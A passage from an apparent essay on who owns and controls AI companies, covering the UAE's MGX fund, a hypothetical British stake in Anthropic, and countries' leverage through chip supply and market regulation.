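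It's also unclear how much MGX's AI shares belong to the public. The fund's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Emiratis can't vote him out, and most people who live in the country aren't citizens. The shares might pay for good schools and hospitals, but the people who use those services don't control the fund.

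### Money without a say

A democratic country could do what Norway does and buy small stakes in companies all over the world. Suppose Britain put $100 billion into a global index fund and 1 percent of it went into Anthropic. Britain would own $1 billion of a $1.5 trillion company, or about 0.07 percent. If the shares tripled, the gain would be about $29 for each person in Britain. But the fund would have no real influence over Anthropic, and Britain would have to borrow the $100 billion or raise it in tax.

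Countries have more influence over AI companies through what they sell and regulate than through owning shares. The Netherlands owns no large stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI's chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The European Union can keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people. A government that used these powers might hurt its own exporters or leave its citizens with worse AI. A poor country with no chip industry, a small market and no money to invest has none of them. Its people would have to rely on gifts, such as those promised under the Windfall Clause, or on a treaty that gave them rights without making them buy shares.
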